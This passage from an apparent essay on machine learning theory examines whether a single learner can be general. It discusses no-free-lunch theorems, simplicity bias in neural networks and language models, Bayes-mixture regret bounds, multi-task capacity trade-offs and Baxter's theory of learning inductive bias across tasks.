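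Therefore, no single computable learner can learn everything computable, even with unlimited time and memory. Hassabis's claim holds in a weaker form, as a statement about architectures. For each computable sequence, a universal machine could run some program that predicts it. This still distinguishes a universal machine from Deep Blue, whose design confined it to chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues have shown that every real learner leaves almost all possible problems out of reach. If Hassabis is right about brains, their design does not confine them to a fixed list of tasks. Both conclusions can be true. The small fraction of problems within a learner's reach might include nearly all the problems that anyone will ever meet, or hardly any of them, and we can't tell which by counting the possible problems.

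### How regular real tasks are

The case for generality therefore rests on the empirical premise that real-world tasks are far more regular than tasks drawn at random. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues for this premise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A million heads in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them. As with LeCun's 100-bit strings, hardly any random sequences have a description much shorter than the sequence itself.

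In one test, Goldblum and colleagues used ordinary compression software to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, including the decompression program each time. If the reviews were uniformly random, the probability of compressing them that far would be below 10^−1,292,913,987. When the researchers shuffled the data first, the compressed sizes rose to 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes, so the saving did not come only from an inefficient original format. The test rules out uniform randomness, which hardly anyone believed in. It also covers only the inputs, while a learner needs a regular relation between inputs and labels.

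To test that relation, the researchers compressed the labels with trained neural networks. Imagine sending a list of labels to someone who already has the inputs. You first send the network, and then encode each label using the probability that the network gives it. A yes-or-no label normally costs one bit, but if the network gave the correct answer 90%, it costs only about 0.15 bits. With n inputs X, labels Y and a classifier p, this gives

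$$\frac{K(Y\mid X)}{n}\le\frac{\mathrm{CE}}{\ln 2}+\frac{K(p)+2\log_2K(p)+c}{n}$$

The left side is the complexity of the labels per example, given the inputs. CE is the classifier's average cross-entropy loss, K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier, and c is a small constant. As n grows, the program's length is spread over more labels, so the second term shrinks. The method compressed the labels of two standard image datasets, and of most of a varied group of tabular datasets, to well below the size of a plain list. The researchers had first balanced the classes in the tabular datasets, so the saving there could not come from one label being more common.

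The inequality also yields a new no-free-lunch theorem. Random labels are almost always incompressible, so no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough set of them. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the original theorem describes data on which learning is impossible, unlike real data.

A single learner can be broad only if different tasks also share the same kind of regularity. The researchers tested this with convolutional networks, which were designed for images and are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They turned tables of data about airline delays, clicks on advertisements and other subjects into images by making each column a pixel. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special connection, yet the networks still predicted well. A bound on their error, calculated from how far the trained networks could be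 compressed, came close to their actual error on new data. The researchers infer that a preference for simple functions explains almost all of this success. The result is good evidence that a learner designed for one kind of task can have a useful bias on another, though it does not show that the networks matched a method designed for tables.

### Whether the learners prefer simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether language models share this preference for simplicity. They generated whole-number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, much as it does in Solomonoff induction. Larger versions of GPT-3 assigned simple sequences a higher probability than smaller versions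 did.

GPT-3 might have acquired this preference from its training text, so the researchers ran a similar test on untrained versions of GPT-2, an earlier model. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols from each of three sizes of the model. On their measure, uniformly random sequences have an average complexity of 98.36.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
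| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The preference that exists before training is tiny, though the number of samples puts it statistically beyond doubt. Nearly all of the preference in the finished model came from training on text. This supports the idea that general learners get their breadth from the distribution that shaped them, and weakens the suggestion that a language model's architecture alone makes it a general learner.

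Smaller networks may have a stronger bias from the start. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) attributes much of their success to an intrinsic bias in which a function's probability halves with each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions doubles with each bit, so the bias can cancel this growth and keep complex functions from dominating simple ones. The researchers warn that too strong a bias toward simplicity makes complex functions hard to find, so the learner is less versatile.

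Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a learner can allow for many functions while preferring the simple ones. They combined GoogLeNet, a small image network that does well on small datasets, with a larger network called Swin, and penalised reliance on the larger one. On CIFAR-10, a small dataset, the combination and GoogLeNet alone both scored 93.8%, while Swin scored 74.7%. On ImageNet, which is much larger, the combination scored 83.2%, GoogLeNet 69.8% and Swin 83.6%. The combination therefore matched or nearly matched the better network on both datasets. All of these tasks were image classification, though, so the result shows breadth across amounts of data more than across subjects.

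### Objections and later tests

Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their observations may not hold for all datasets, because no proof can establish how real data is distributed. Ebtekar and colleagues raise a deeper objection by asking which language the complexity is low relative to, and why. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and past success with one language does not prove that the same language will suit the next task.

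Ebtekar and colleagues answer by replacing absolute simplicity with accessibility. Someone who knows *Hamlet* can specify the whole play in a few words, while someone who doesn't would need the full text. They therefore let Solomonoff induction use all the information a learner already has, and prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains further information about the data. This partly answers LeCun's point that a pattern depends on the observer. The dependence remains, but the proof shows how to predict as well as possible from a given observer's position. However, the guarantee is only relative to other predictors, and in a world without patterns all of them would fail.

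In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object to explaining the success of neural networks by saying that the world is simple. They argue that the world's simplicity cannot explain the success if the success is the evidence for that simplicity. They suggest instead that people may make data simpler by how they collect and classify it, or that a preference for simplicity may suit only certain domains.

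If curation makes datasets regular, then tests on standard collections overstate how regular other tasks are. If a bias towards simplicity helps only on some kinds of task, a learner with one fixed bias will be less general than Goldblum and colleagues suppose. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the second possibility in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* They used meta-learning to give networks different biases by adjusting their activation functions, the formulas that determine how each unit responds to its input. On image tasks, the best formulas were nearly identical to the standard ones, which favour simple functions. On several other tasks, a bias towards greater complexity worked better. These tasks were still far from random, so the results are consistent with the premise that real tasks are regular, but they count against the idea that one fixed degree of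 simplicity suits them all.

Regularity also comes in degrees, and *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) measures it with Rényi entropy, which describes how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The exponential of this entropy is roughly the number of possibilities the distribution effectively uses. For example, there are about 10^30 possible images of 100 black or white pixels. If a distribution effectively uses only a million of them, roughly a million examples are enough for performance on the training data to reliably predict performance on new data. A no-free-lunch theorem still holds for such uneven distributions, so regularity reduces the data a learner needs without removing the limit.

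A more direct test of shared structure is to train a model on data unrelated to the real world. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the output of random computations. Without further training, the model could predict a variety of simple datasets, and its predictions improved with scale. With further training on real-world data, it learned faster and generalised better than a model without this pre-training. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model that never sees real text during training and must infer the structure of natural language from its input alone.

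*PRECOCIAL* (2026) reports a search for programs that generate useful training data. Programs tuned for two puzzles, stacking blocks and pushing boxes around a warehouse, prepared networks for four language datasets about as well as programs tuned for those datasets. The researchers think that skills such as handling nested structures and tracking a changing state carry over. Their tests found no significant difference between the two kinds of program. This is weaker evidence than a positive effect, but it is what one would expect if puzzles and language share structure.

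These experiments fit the premise well, since random programs tend to produce regular data and models trained on that data do better on real tasks. However, the data may not account for all of the improvement. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, the networks must also have a suitable bias of their own.

Training on artificial data alone could not teach a model facts about a particular world. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), whose experiments use models with fewer than 25 million parameters, distinguishes this contingent information from universal structure. A model might learn from artificial data how to follow a nested sentence, but it would need information from the real world to learn the name of France's capital.

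## What a learner loses by covering many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues expect a broad learner to fall behind specialists because every extra task uses some of a finite supply of energy. Yudkowsky, in his MIRI reply to Chollet, thinks a predictor built for one coin does only slightly better than Laplace's rule, which can learn the bias of any coin. These claims concern different losses. A broad learner makes a few extra errors while it finds out which task it faces. It also has to store what it must remember about all its tasks, which can take a very large amount of memory.

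### The best predictor for a task distribution

Let P(θ) be the probability of drawing task θ, and P(x | θ) the probability that this task produces the sequence of observations x. A predictor π gives a probability to each observation in turn, and multiplying these gives its probability π(x) for the whole sequence. Its total log loss is −log₂ π(x). Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, average this loss over all tasks and sequences:

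$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\,[-\log_2\pi(x)]=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2\pi(x),\qquad P(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)$$

On the right, the separate tasks have disappeared and only their mixture P(x) remains. The best choice of π is P itself. To see why, subtract the average loss of P from that of any other π and use the fact that ln z is never more than z − 1:

$$\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_x P(x)\left(1-\frac{\pi(x)}{P(x)}\right)\ \ge\ 0$$

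The difference is zero only if π equals P, so the Bayes mixture is the unique best predictor.

The outer loop can approximate this predictor without computing the sum or telling the network which task it faces. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network this way on 100,000 sequences of ten coin flips. The ideal predictor here, Laplace's rule, depends only on the totals of heads and tails, so HT and TH should leave the learner in the same state. They plotted the network's memory states and found a lattice that looked, by eye, strikingly similar to the one this rule predicts. They warn that the network's behaviour on sequences longer than ten flips depends on how well it generalises.

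### How much the mixture loses

Now compare the mixture with a specialist that predicts with the true task's own probabilities, P(x | θ). The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them: P(x) ≥ P(θ) P(x | θ). Taking logarithms gives

$$\big[-\log_2 P(x)\big]-\big[-\log_2 P(x\mid\theta)\big]\ \le\ \log_2\frac{1}{P(\theta)}$$

The left side is the mixture's excess loss, which researchers call regret or redundancy. The same inequality limits the losses of Solomonoff induction. With K equally likely tasks, the excess is at most log₂ K bits, which is 10 bits for 1,024 tasks and about 20 bits for a million. This limit is the same for every sequence, whatever its length. If a learner covers a million tasks and makes a million predictions, its average loss per prediction exceeds the specialist's by at most 0.00002 bits. The excess can be larger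 on an improbable task than on a common one. If a task has a probability of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits even if there is only one other task.

Averaged over tasks and data, the excess is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\log_2\frac{P(x\mid\theta)}{P(x)}=I(\theta;x)$$

This quantity is the mutual information between the task and the data, the number of bits by which the data reduce uncertainty about the task. It cannot exceed log₂ K, the total uncertainty among K equally likely tasks. The mixture's extra loss therefore equals, on average, the information the data provide about which task it faces. Combining two tasks that always produce the same data adds no loss.

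A real network has a larger excess loss because it is not a perfect mixture. *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (2025) splits a predictor's average excess loss, for one prediction after a batch of data, into a mutual information and a measure of how far the predictor's probabilities are from the mixture's.

No method can avoid the first term. *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) reviews a classical theorem about the smallest average excess that a predictor can guarantee on every task in a class. This minimum equals the largest mutual information that any choice of task probabilities produces, and a Bayes mixture achieves it. If the data eventually distinguish all K tasks, the minimum approaches log₂ K. *Logistic Regression Regret* (2020) uses a related result to show that, for any algorithm facing M distinguishable sources, some sequence forces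 an excess of about log M.

### The price for coins

The bound by itself says nothing about Laplace's rule, which gives any exact bias a probability of zero. But a direct calculation is possible. The rule makes every number of heads from 0 to n equally likely, and every ordering of a given number of heads equally likely. It therefore gives a particular sequence with k heads the probability

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

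A specialist for a coin of bias p gives the same sequence the probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying this by the number of orderings gives the probability of k heads in any order, which cannot exceed 1. The specialist's probability is therefore at most n + 1 times that of Laplace's rule. Over 1,000 flips, the rule loses at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, to any such specialist.

Laplace's rule usually loses less than this. If a coin with bias 0.73 lands heads exactly 730 times in 1,000 flips, the specialist for that coin has a total loss of 841.5 bits and Laplace's rule has 846.3, a gap of 4.8 bits. Averaged over all the sequences the coin might produce, the gap is 4.1 bits, because when the share of heads differs from 0.73, the rule adjusts to the actual frequency and the specialist does not. The table gives the rule's average excess loss over the specialist for two coins.

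| Average excess loss over 1,000 flips, in bits | Coin of bias 0.73 | Coin of bias 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.73 | 0 | 1,423 |
| Always 0.07 | 1,987 | 0 |
| Always 0.50 | 159 | 634 |
| Laplace's rule | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Equal mixture of "always 0.73" and "always 0.07" | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The specialist for the first coin has a loss about 4 bits lower than Laplace's rule on that coin and about 1,420 bits higher on the other. If these are the only two coins, Laplace's rule has the lower average loss unless the first is drawn more than 99.7% of the time. The mixture in the last row loses less than Laplace's rule because it covers only two coins and only has to identify which of them is being flipped.

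Laplace's rule loses more bits as the sequence gets longer, because more flips allow a finer estimate of the bias, but the loss grows slowly. Over a million flips of the first coin, it is about 9 bits. According to *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026), Clarke and Barron proved in 1990 that for a regular family of tasks with d adjustable numbers, the excess loss over T observations is (d/2) log T plus a constant. A coin has one such number. For a family with 100 of them, the excess would be roughly 1,000 bits over a million observations, or only a thousandth of a bit per observation.

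### Where the result stops

These figures assume that the true task belongs to the class the mixture covers. On 1,000 flips that strictly alternate, Laplace's rule loses about 1,005 bits, while a predictor built for alternation loses none. The bound still holds, but it only compares Laplace's rule with fixed-bias predictors, and all of those do badly on this sequence too.

The calculation also ignores limits on memory and computation. A predictor that always outputs 0.73 needs no memory, whereas Laplace's rule has to keep two counts that never stop growing. If a predictor has only ten memory states, with one fixed probability for each, some coin has a bias at least 0.05 away from all ten probabilities. On that coin, the predictor loses at least 0.007 bits per flip to the specialist. Over a million flips it loses more than 7,000 bits, whereas Laplace's rule loses at most 20. With limited memory,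 the loss from covering many tasks can grow in proportion to the length of the task.

More memory reduces this loss. *Finite-Memory Prediction as Well as the Empirical Mean* (2011) presents predictors, judged by squared error, whose excess loss approaches zero as the number of memory states grows. In *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz say they know of no non-trivial problem for which anyone has fully worked out the trade-off between memory and the number of examples.

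How much memory a learner needs depends on the structure of its tasks. For coins, the order of the flips doesn't matter, so after 1,000 flips the learner has only 1,001 situations to distinguish. If every detail of the order mattered, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Ortega and colleagues call this exponential growth the worst case. They also acknowledge that the outer loop can require a great deal of computation. The log₂ K bound doesn't include that computation, because it covers only the errors of the finished learner.

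A further assumption is that the task stays the same throughout. Suppose someone secretly replaces the 0.73 coin with the 0.07 coin after 500 flips. By then the equal mixture of the two specialists puts so much weight on the first coin that the remaining 500 flips cannot reverse it, and it loses about 710 bits relative to a predictor built for that switch. A mixture over a broader class would avoid most of this loss. There are 1,998 ways to start with either coin and switch once during 1,000 flips, so an equal mixture over all of them would lose at most 11 bits. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) applies meta-learning to changing sources of this kind. Ortega and colleagues also consider it restrictive and unrealistic to assume that the distribution of tasks itself never changes.

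Adding up the losses gives an error on the first flip the same weight as one on the last. Yudkowsky makes an exception for cases in which the first few flips matter greatly for survival. If a creature dies unless it guesses the first flip of the 0.73 coin correctly, a specialist survives 73% of the time, while a creature using Laplace's rule, which starts at 50–50, survives half the time. About 2.5 of the 4.1 bits that the rule loses on this coin are lost in the first 100 flips. Ortega and colleagues warn that minimising average loss ignores how widely the loss varies, which can produce brittle strategies when the learner's model is wrong.

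A learner that covers many tasks can lose more by acting than by predicting, because it may have to make mistakes to find out which task it has. Suppose a lock has 1,024 equally likely combinations, and a failed attempt reveals only that the combination was wrong. A specialist opens it on the first attempt, while a learner that covers all the combinations needs about 512 attempts on average. The limit of 10 bits applies to predicting a sequence that the learner's actions don't affect.

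### Finite energy and shared structure

The argument from finite energy concerns the resources that the bound leaves out. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, gives it a precise form for a network that computes one shared set of features, Z, from each input and then answers T different questions from those features:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(Z;Y_t)\ \le\ C+\mathrm{TC}$$

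Y_t is the correct answer to question t, and C is the largest number of bits that the features may carry about the input. TC, the total correlation, measures how much the answers overlap. It is the sum of the uncertainties of the individual answers minus the uncertainty of all the answers together.

Suppose the network must answer ten yes-or-no questions about each picture, and each answer is "yes" half the time. If the answers are independent, TC is zero, and features with a capacity of 5 bits can supply only half a bit per answer on average. If three answers are independent and the other seven follow from them, the separate uncertainties add up to 10 bits but the joint uncertainty is 3 bits, so TC is 7 bits. The network can then answer all ten questions perfectly from features that carry only those 3 bits.

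When a network with a capacity of C bits learns T independent tasks, the average share per task is at most C/T, which falls towards zero as T grows, as Goldfeder and colleagues say. Khan shows that giving each task at least b bits requires a capacity of at least Tb. The argument weakens as tasks overlap, because the same bits can serve several of them. But a network of fixed capacity can serve an unlimited number of tasks only if later ones add almost nothing new. This is a stronger condition than the regularity that Goldblum and colleagues found in real data, because two tasks can both be simple without either helping with the other. For example, learning the capital of one country doesn't help a network learn the capital of another.

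Khan's bound applies to features that must serve every task. A network can also have private features for each task, which reduce interference, but their capacities also count toward the total. Khan's experiments with small modules added to a pre-trained model supported a compromise in which similar tasks share a module. This worked better than sharing modules among random groups of the same size.

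The two disadvantages of breadth can differ enormously in size for the same learner. Suppose a learner covers a million unrelated tasks that each take 1,000 bits to describe. It loses at most 20 bits to a specialist while it identifies the task, but it has to store a billion bits of descriptions. Laplace's rule, by contrast, covers infinitely many coins with a single short formula. The energy argument is strong against a learner that has to store a separate description of each task, but it has little force against one that covers all its tasks with a short formula.

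### How model size changes the cost

A learner with limited capacity cannot keep everything it needs for many unrelated tasks. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) study what a network drops when it trains on a mixture of tasks. In their mathematical model, each task depends on a set of features that vary in importance, and different tasks share no features. A network with N units can keep N features. They prove that total loss is lowest when the network keeps the N features that score highest on importance multiplied by the frequency of the feature's task.

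For example, suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's fourth feature scores 0.95/16, or 0.059, which is higher than the rare task's first feature, which scores 0.05. A network with four units therefore uses all four for the common task, however much data it is trained on. The table shows the share of the original error that remains.

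| Units | Common task, shared network | Rare task, shared network | Either task, network of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| 5 | 13% | 39% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 0.6% |

Covering many tasks increases error very little on the common task here, and most of the increase is on the rare task. At 100 units, the general learner's error on the rare task is still more than five times the specialist's, but both errors are small.

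Huang and colleagues trained networks of various widths on 32 such tasks, and the results matched their predictions. Training the networks for up to ten times longer did not help. The networks could learn each task on its own, so the failures came from competition between the tasks.

To see how the competition works, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then presented many examples of it together, which kept its overall frequency the same. Small networks learned some of the task each time, then lost it as training on the common tasks overwrote the change. Larger networks kept enough to build on when the task next appeared. Once a network has learned the common tasks well, training on them changes its weights only slightly and so erases less of what it has learned about rare ones.

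The researchers found the same pattern in language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. They inserted two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition, into ordinary training text, using arbitrary symbols in place of numbers. The frequency of the tasks ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they also succeeded on examples that had not appeared in training. Two artificial tasks are a narrow test, and the researchers did not examine the largest current models.

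These results support the sceptics for small models, because a small network that fails at a rare task when trained on many tasks could have learned it if trained on that task alone. They also show that the penalty shrinks as models grow, even for tasks with no features in common. Huang and colleagues add that presenting a wanted task more often may teach it more efficiently than building a larger model would. Choosing the training data this way makes the model somewhat more specialised.

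## What theory guarantees about tasks the learner has not met

The log₂ K bound applies to a learner that already covers the true task. A system that learns from experience has trained on only a sample of tasks, and it needs a bias that also suits new ones. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, proved that a bias that works on enough training tasks will probably work on new tasks if they come from the same distribution.

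### Learning a bias

In ordinary learning theory, a learner chooses a function from a hypothesis space, a set of functions fixed in advance. This set represents the learner's inductive bias. If it contains no good solution, no amount of data will help, and if it contains too many functions, the learner needs many examples to choose among them. The ideal space would contain only the right function, but finding that space means solving the task.

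Baxter therefore considers many related tasks at once, such as telling the letter A from all other characters, or B from all others. Preprocessing that undoes small rotations and shifts helps with every one of these tasks, including those for characters the system has never seen. This preprocessing is a bias that a system could learn from a sample of characters.

In the model, each task P is a probability distribution over labelled examples, and a task distribution Q, which Baxter calls the environment, determines how often each task occurs. The designer supplies a family of hypothesis spaces. The learner must choose one space from the family and use it for all later tasks. The error of a space H is

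$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal H)=\int \inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathrm{er}_P(h)\,dQ(P)$$

Here er_P(h) is the average loss of function h on task P, on a scale from 0 to 1. The infimum is the lowest loss any function in the space can achieve on that task, and the integral averages these values over tasks. A space has a low error if it contains a good solution to most tasks, even if a learner would need many examples to find it.

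For example, suppose objects are red or blue, round or square, and large or small, which makes eight equally common kinds. In 90% of tasks the correct answer is "yes" for one shape and "no" for the other, and in the remaining 10% it depends on colour in the same way. The family contains three spaces, one of rules that depend only on shape, one of rules that depend only on colour, and one of rules that depend only on size. The shape space has a perfect rule for every shape task but can do no better than chance on a colour task, so its error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The colour space has an error of 0.45 and the size space 0.5.

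The space of all 256 possible rules would have zero error. But a learner using it would have to see all eight kinds of object to learn the rule, while a learner using the shape space needs to see only one round object and one square one.

### How many tasks and examples are enough

The learner doesn't know Q, so it cannot calculate these errors. Instead it draws n tasks from Q and m examples of each. For every space, it finds the lowest error that any function in the space achieves on each task's examples, and averages over the n tasks. Call this average the training error of the space. Baxter's main theorem requires

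$$n\ge\max\left\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,C_1}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\},\qquad m\ge\max\left\{\frac{256}{n\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,C_n}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every space in the family then has a true error at most ε above its training error. C₁ is the capacity of the family, roughly the number of spaces needed to approximate every space in the family to within ε/32. C_n is the corresponding number for lists of n functions, one per task, all from the same space.

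For the three spaces above, C₁ is at most 3. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 158,000 tasks and 35,500 examples per task, which is absurd for only eight kinds of object. The constants are large because the theorem covers any task distribution, noisy labels and infinite families. If the labels have no noise and the learner sees every kind of object in each task, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, reduces the requirement to about 205 tasks.

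The theorem is more useful for showing how the number of tasks needed grows. That number depends on the logarithm of the family's capacity, so a family of a million spaces needs about 484,000 tasks, only three times as many as a family of three.

A learner with a low average error can still fail completely on some tasks, but the low average limits how common such tasks are. If the average is 0.05, at most 10% of tasks can have an error of 0.5 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.05. The shape space reaches this limit because it does no better than chance on the 10% of tasks that depend on colour.

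### Sharing features across tasks

According to Baxter's bound, the number of examples needed per task never rises as tasks are added, and at best it falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tasks. How much it falls depends on what the tasks share. Baxter works out the case of a neural network whose first layers use W adjustable weights to compute k features of the input. All tasks share these features, and each task has its own output unit, which combines them using about k more weights.

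Learning n tasks means setting W + nk weights in total. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so each task has to supply about

$$k+\frac{W}{n}$$

examples, multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracy required. The table leaves out this factor and takes k = 50 and W = 100,000.

| Number of tasks | Examples per task | Total examples, shared features | Total examples, each task learned separately |
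|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,050 | 100,050 | 100,050 |
| 10 | 10,050 | 100,500 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 1,050 | 105,000 | about 10 million |
| 1,000 | 150 | 150,000 | about 100 million |
| 100,000 | 51 | 5.1 million | about 10 billion |

With 1,000 tasks, a learner that has to find the features needs 150 examples per task, compared with 50 if it were given them. For networks with yes-or-no features, Baxter also proves a nearly matching lower bound, which means that any algorithm given many fewer examples per task will fail on some set of n tasks.

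This result qualifies Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that a learner with more tasks must split a fixed budget among them. Here the budget is data, and a learner that covers 1,000 tasks needs far less data per task than a specialist does. As with Khan's bound on capacity, the saving disappears if every task needs its own features.

Doing well on the training tasks takes less data than preparing for new ones. In the example, 150 examples of each task are enough for the 1,000 training tasks, but the guarantee for unseen tasks requires about W tasks, or 100,000. With fewer tasks, the features might reflect peculiarities of the training tasks, since 100,000 weights are enough to encode them. Once the guarantee applies, a new task needs only about 50 examples, because the learner sets only the weights of one output unit.

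Baxter could not prove that so many tasks are necessary, and suspected they are not. In an experiment with Peter Bartlett, he trained features with several hundred thousand weights on only 400 Japanese characters, and the features were good enough to classify about 2,600 characters the network had not seen.

Even perfect knowledge of the task distribution leaves some error. *A Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Meta-Learning* (2020) derives lower bounds on any algorithm's error on a new task, for a type of linear regression in which both the tasks and the noise are normally distributed. The simplest case is estimating one unknown number from t noisy measurements. If the noise has variance 1 and the unknown number varies between tasks with variance v, the lowest possible average squared error is 1/(1/v + t). After one measurement, this is 0.01 for v = 0.01, 0.5 for v = 1 and 0.99 for v = 100.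 After 100 measurements, the errors for v = 1 and v = 100 are nearly equal, at 0.0099 and 0.0100. A broader task distribution therefore makes the first few examples of a task much more important, but its breadth affects the error less as examples accumulate.

### The same distribution, and no other

Baxter's theorem holds for every task distribution, even one in which all 256 rules about the eight kinds of object are equally likely, as in the original no-free-lunch theorem. In that case, each of the three spaces has a true error of about 31%, and with enough tasks the learner would observe a training error close to this. The theorem ensures that the training error accurately estimates the true error, but it doesn't ensure that either is low.

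The definition of er_Q also shows how the guarantee weakens when new tasks come from a different distribution. If no task becomes more than B times as probable as before, each task's contribution to the average grows by at most a factor of B, so the new error is at most B times the old one. For example, if colour tasks rise from 10% to 50% of tasks, B is 5. The shape space's error then rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the most the bound allows, because half the tasks now have an error of 0.5.

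If tasks that depend on size begin to appear, B is infinite, because such tasks had zero probability before. The shape space does no better than chance on them, and this could not have been discovered from any number of earlier tasks. These tasks are out-of-distribution in the strict sense, and Baxter's theorem gives no guarantee for them.

A learner can still do well on new tasks without a guarantee. A preprocessing step that corrects rotated Latin letters would probably help with Greek ones too, even if the training distribution contained no Greek. The theorem can't be used to distinguish this case from the one about size and shape, because it includes no information about how the new tasks resemble the old ones.

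### The bias in choosing a bias

The learner can choose only among the spaces the designer put in the family. Baxter calls the choice of family the learner's "hyper-bias". Suppose that in every task, red round objects and blue square ones have the same answer, and red square and blue round ones have the opposite answer. All three spaces then have an error of 0.5, so the learner cannot discover the pattern no matter how many tasks it meets.

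One remedy is to enlarge the family. The original family contains three of the 35 ways to divide the eight kinds of object into two groups of four. Adding the other 32 would raise the number of tasks that Baxter's theorem requires by only about 40%. As with a Bayes mixture, covering more possibilities carries only a small penalty as long as their number stays moderate.

Removing the hyper-bias completely means using a family that contains every possible hypothesis space. If objects have ten yes-or-no properties instead of three, there are 1,024 kinds of object and about 10³⁰⁸ rules. Any set of rules is a possible hypothesis space, so the logarithm of the number of spaces is also around 10³⁰⁸, and a bound based on counting them would require more tasks than that. The family would also include the space of all rules, which fits any training data perfectly and gives no reason to predict one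 label over another for an unseen object.

Baxter acknowledges that choosing a good family may seem as hard as choosing a good space, but argues that it is often much easier. A designer who doesn't know which features matter can assume that some small set will do, provide a large network that can compute many such sets, and use the training tasks to learn which one works. This is a fair description of how people build learning systems, and it greatly reduces what a designer has to know. But the designer has to assume, before seeing the tasks, that a small set of features will serve them all, and that assumption may be false.

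The no-free-lunch problem also applies to task distributions. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) emphasises that his theorems cover more than the case where all problems are equally likely. Loosely speaking, algorithm A generalises better than algorithm B for as many prior distributions as it generalises worse. A method for choosing a bias from past tasks is also an induction algorithm, so the same symmetry applies to it.

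Baxter's theorem is compatible with a result from Ebtekar and colleagues, who showed that if all sequences of tasks are equally likely, ten constant functions in a row reveal nothing about the eleventh task. Treating all sequences as equally likely amounts to being certain that Q is uniform. In their example, two of the eight functions are constant, so ten in a row would then have a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Baxter's theorem allows for such unlucky samples through δ. Someone who did not know Q would more reasonably conclude that it favours constant functions. Baxter's guarantee holds without knowledge of Q, provided that all the tasks are drawn independently from one fixed Q.

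### Choosing among ready-made algorithms

A simpler kind of meta-learning uses past tasks to decide which algorithm from an existing list to run on the next task. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, Liu and Guyon (2021) ask when this can beat a random choice and so, "in some sense", defeat the no-free-lunch theorem. They assume a finite list of algorithms, new tasks from the same distribution as the old ones, and perfect knowledge of that distribution, as if the learner had seen unlimited training tasks. They compare four strategies, from choosing at random to choosing optimally, and identify conditions under which each is optimal.

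Knowing the distribution of tasks may not be enough to choose the best algorithm for a new one. Suppose that algorithm A scores 90% on half of all tasks and 60% on the rest, while B does the reverse. Both average 75%, so their averages give no reason to prefer either. A learner that can recognise from a few examples which kind of task it has will score 90% by choosing the better algorithm for that kind. If A scored higher than B on every task, recognising the task would not help, because the learner should always choose A.

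Liu and Guyon measure the complexity of such a problem by the size of a minimal group of complementary algorithms. In the example, this group has two members, and the system works much like the models Goldfeder and colleagues describe, which have many experts and a router.

### What one task's data is worth to another

Baxter's guarantee concerns the average over all tasks. Someone who cares about one task, such as diagnosing patients at one hospital, wants to know whether data from other hospitals will help there. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) study this problem in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*. They consider what should be a favourable case, where the same classifier is the best available for every task.

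The transfer exponent, ρ, measures how useful a source task is to a target task. Roughly, n source examples are as useful as n^(1/ρ) target examples. So 10,000 source examples are as useful as about 10,000 target examples if ρ is 1, 100 if ρ is 2, and 10 if ρ is 4.

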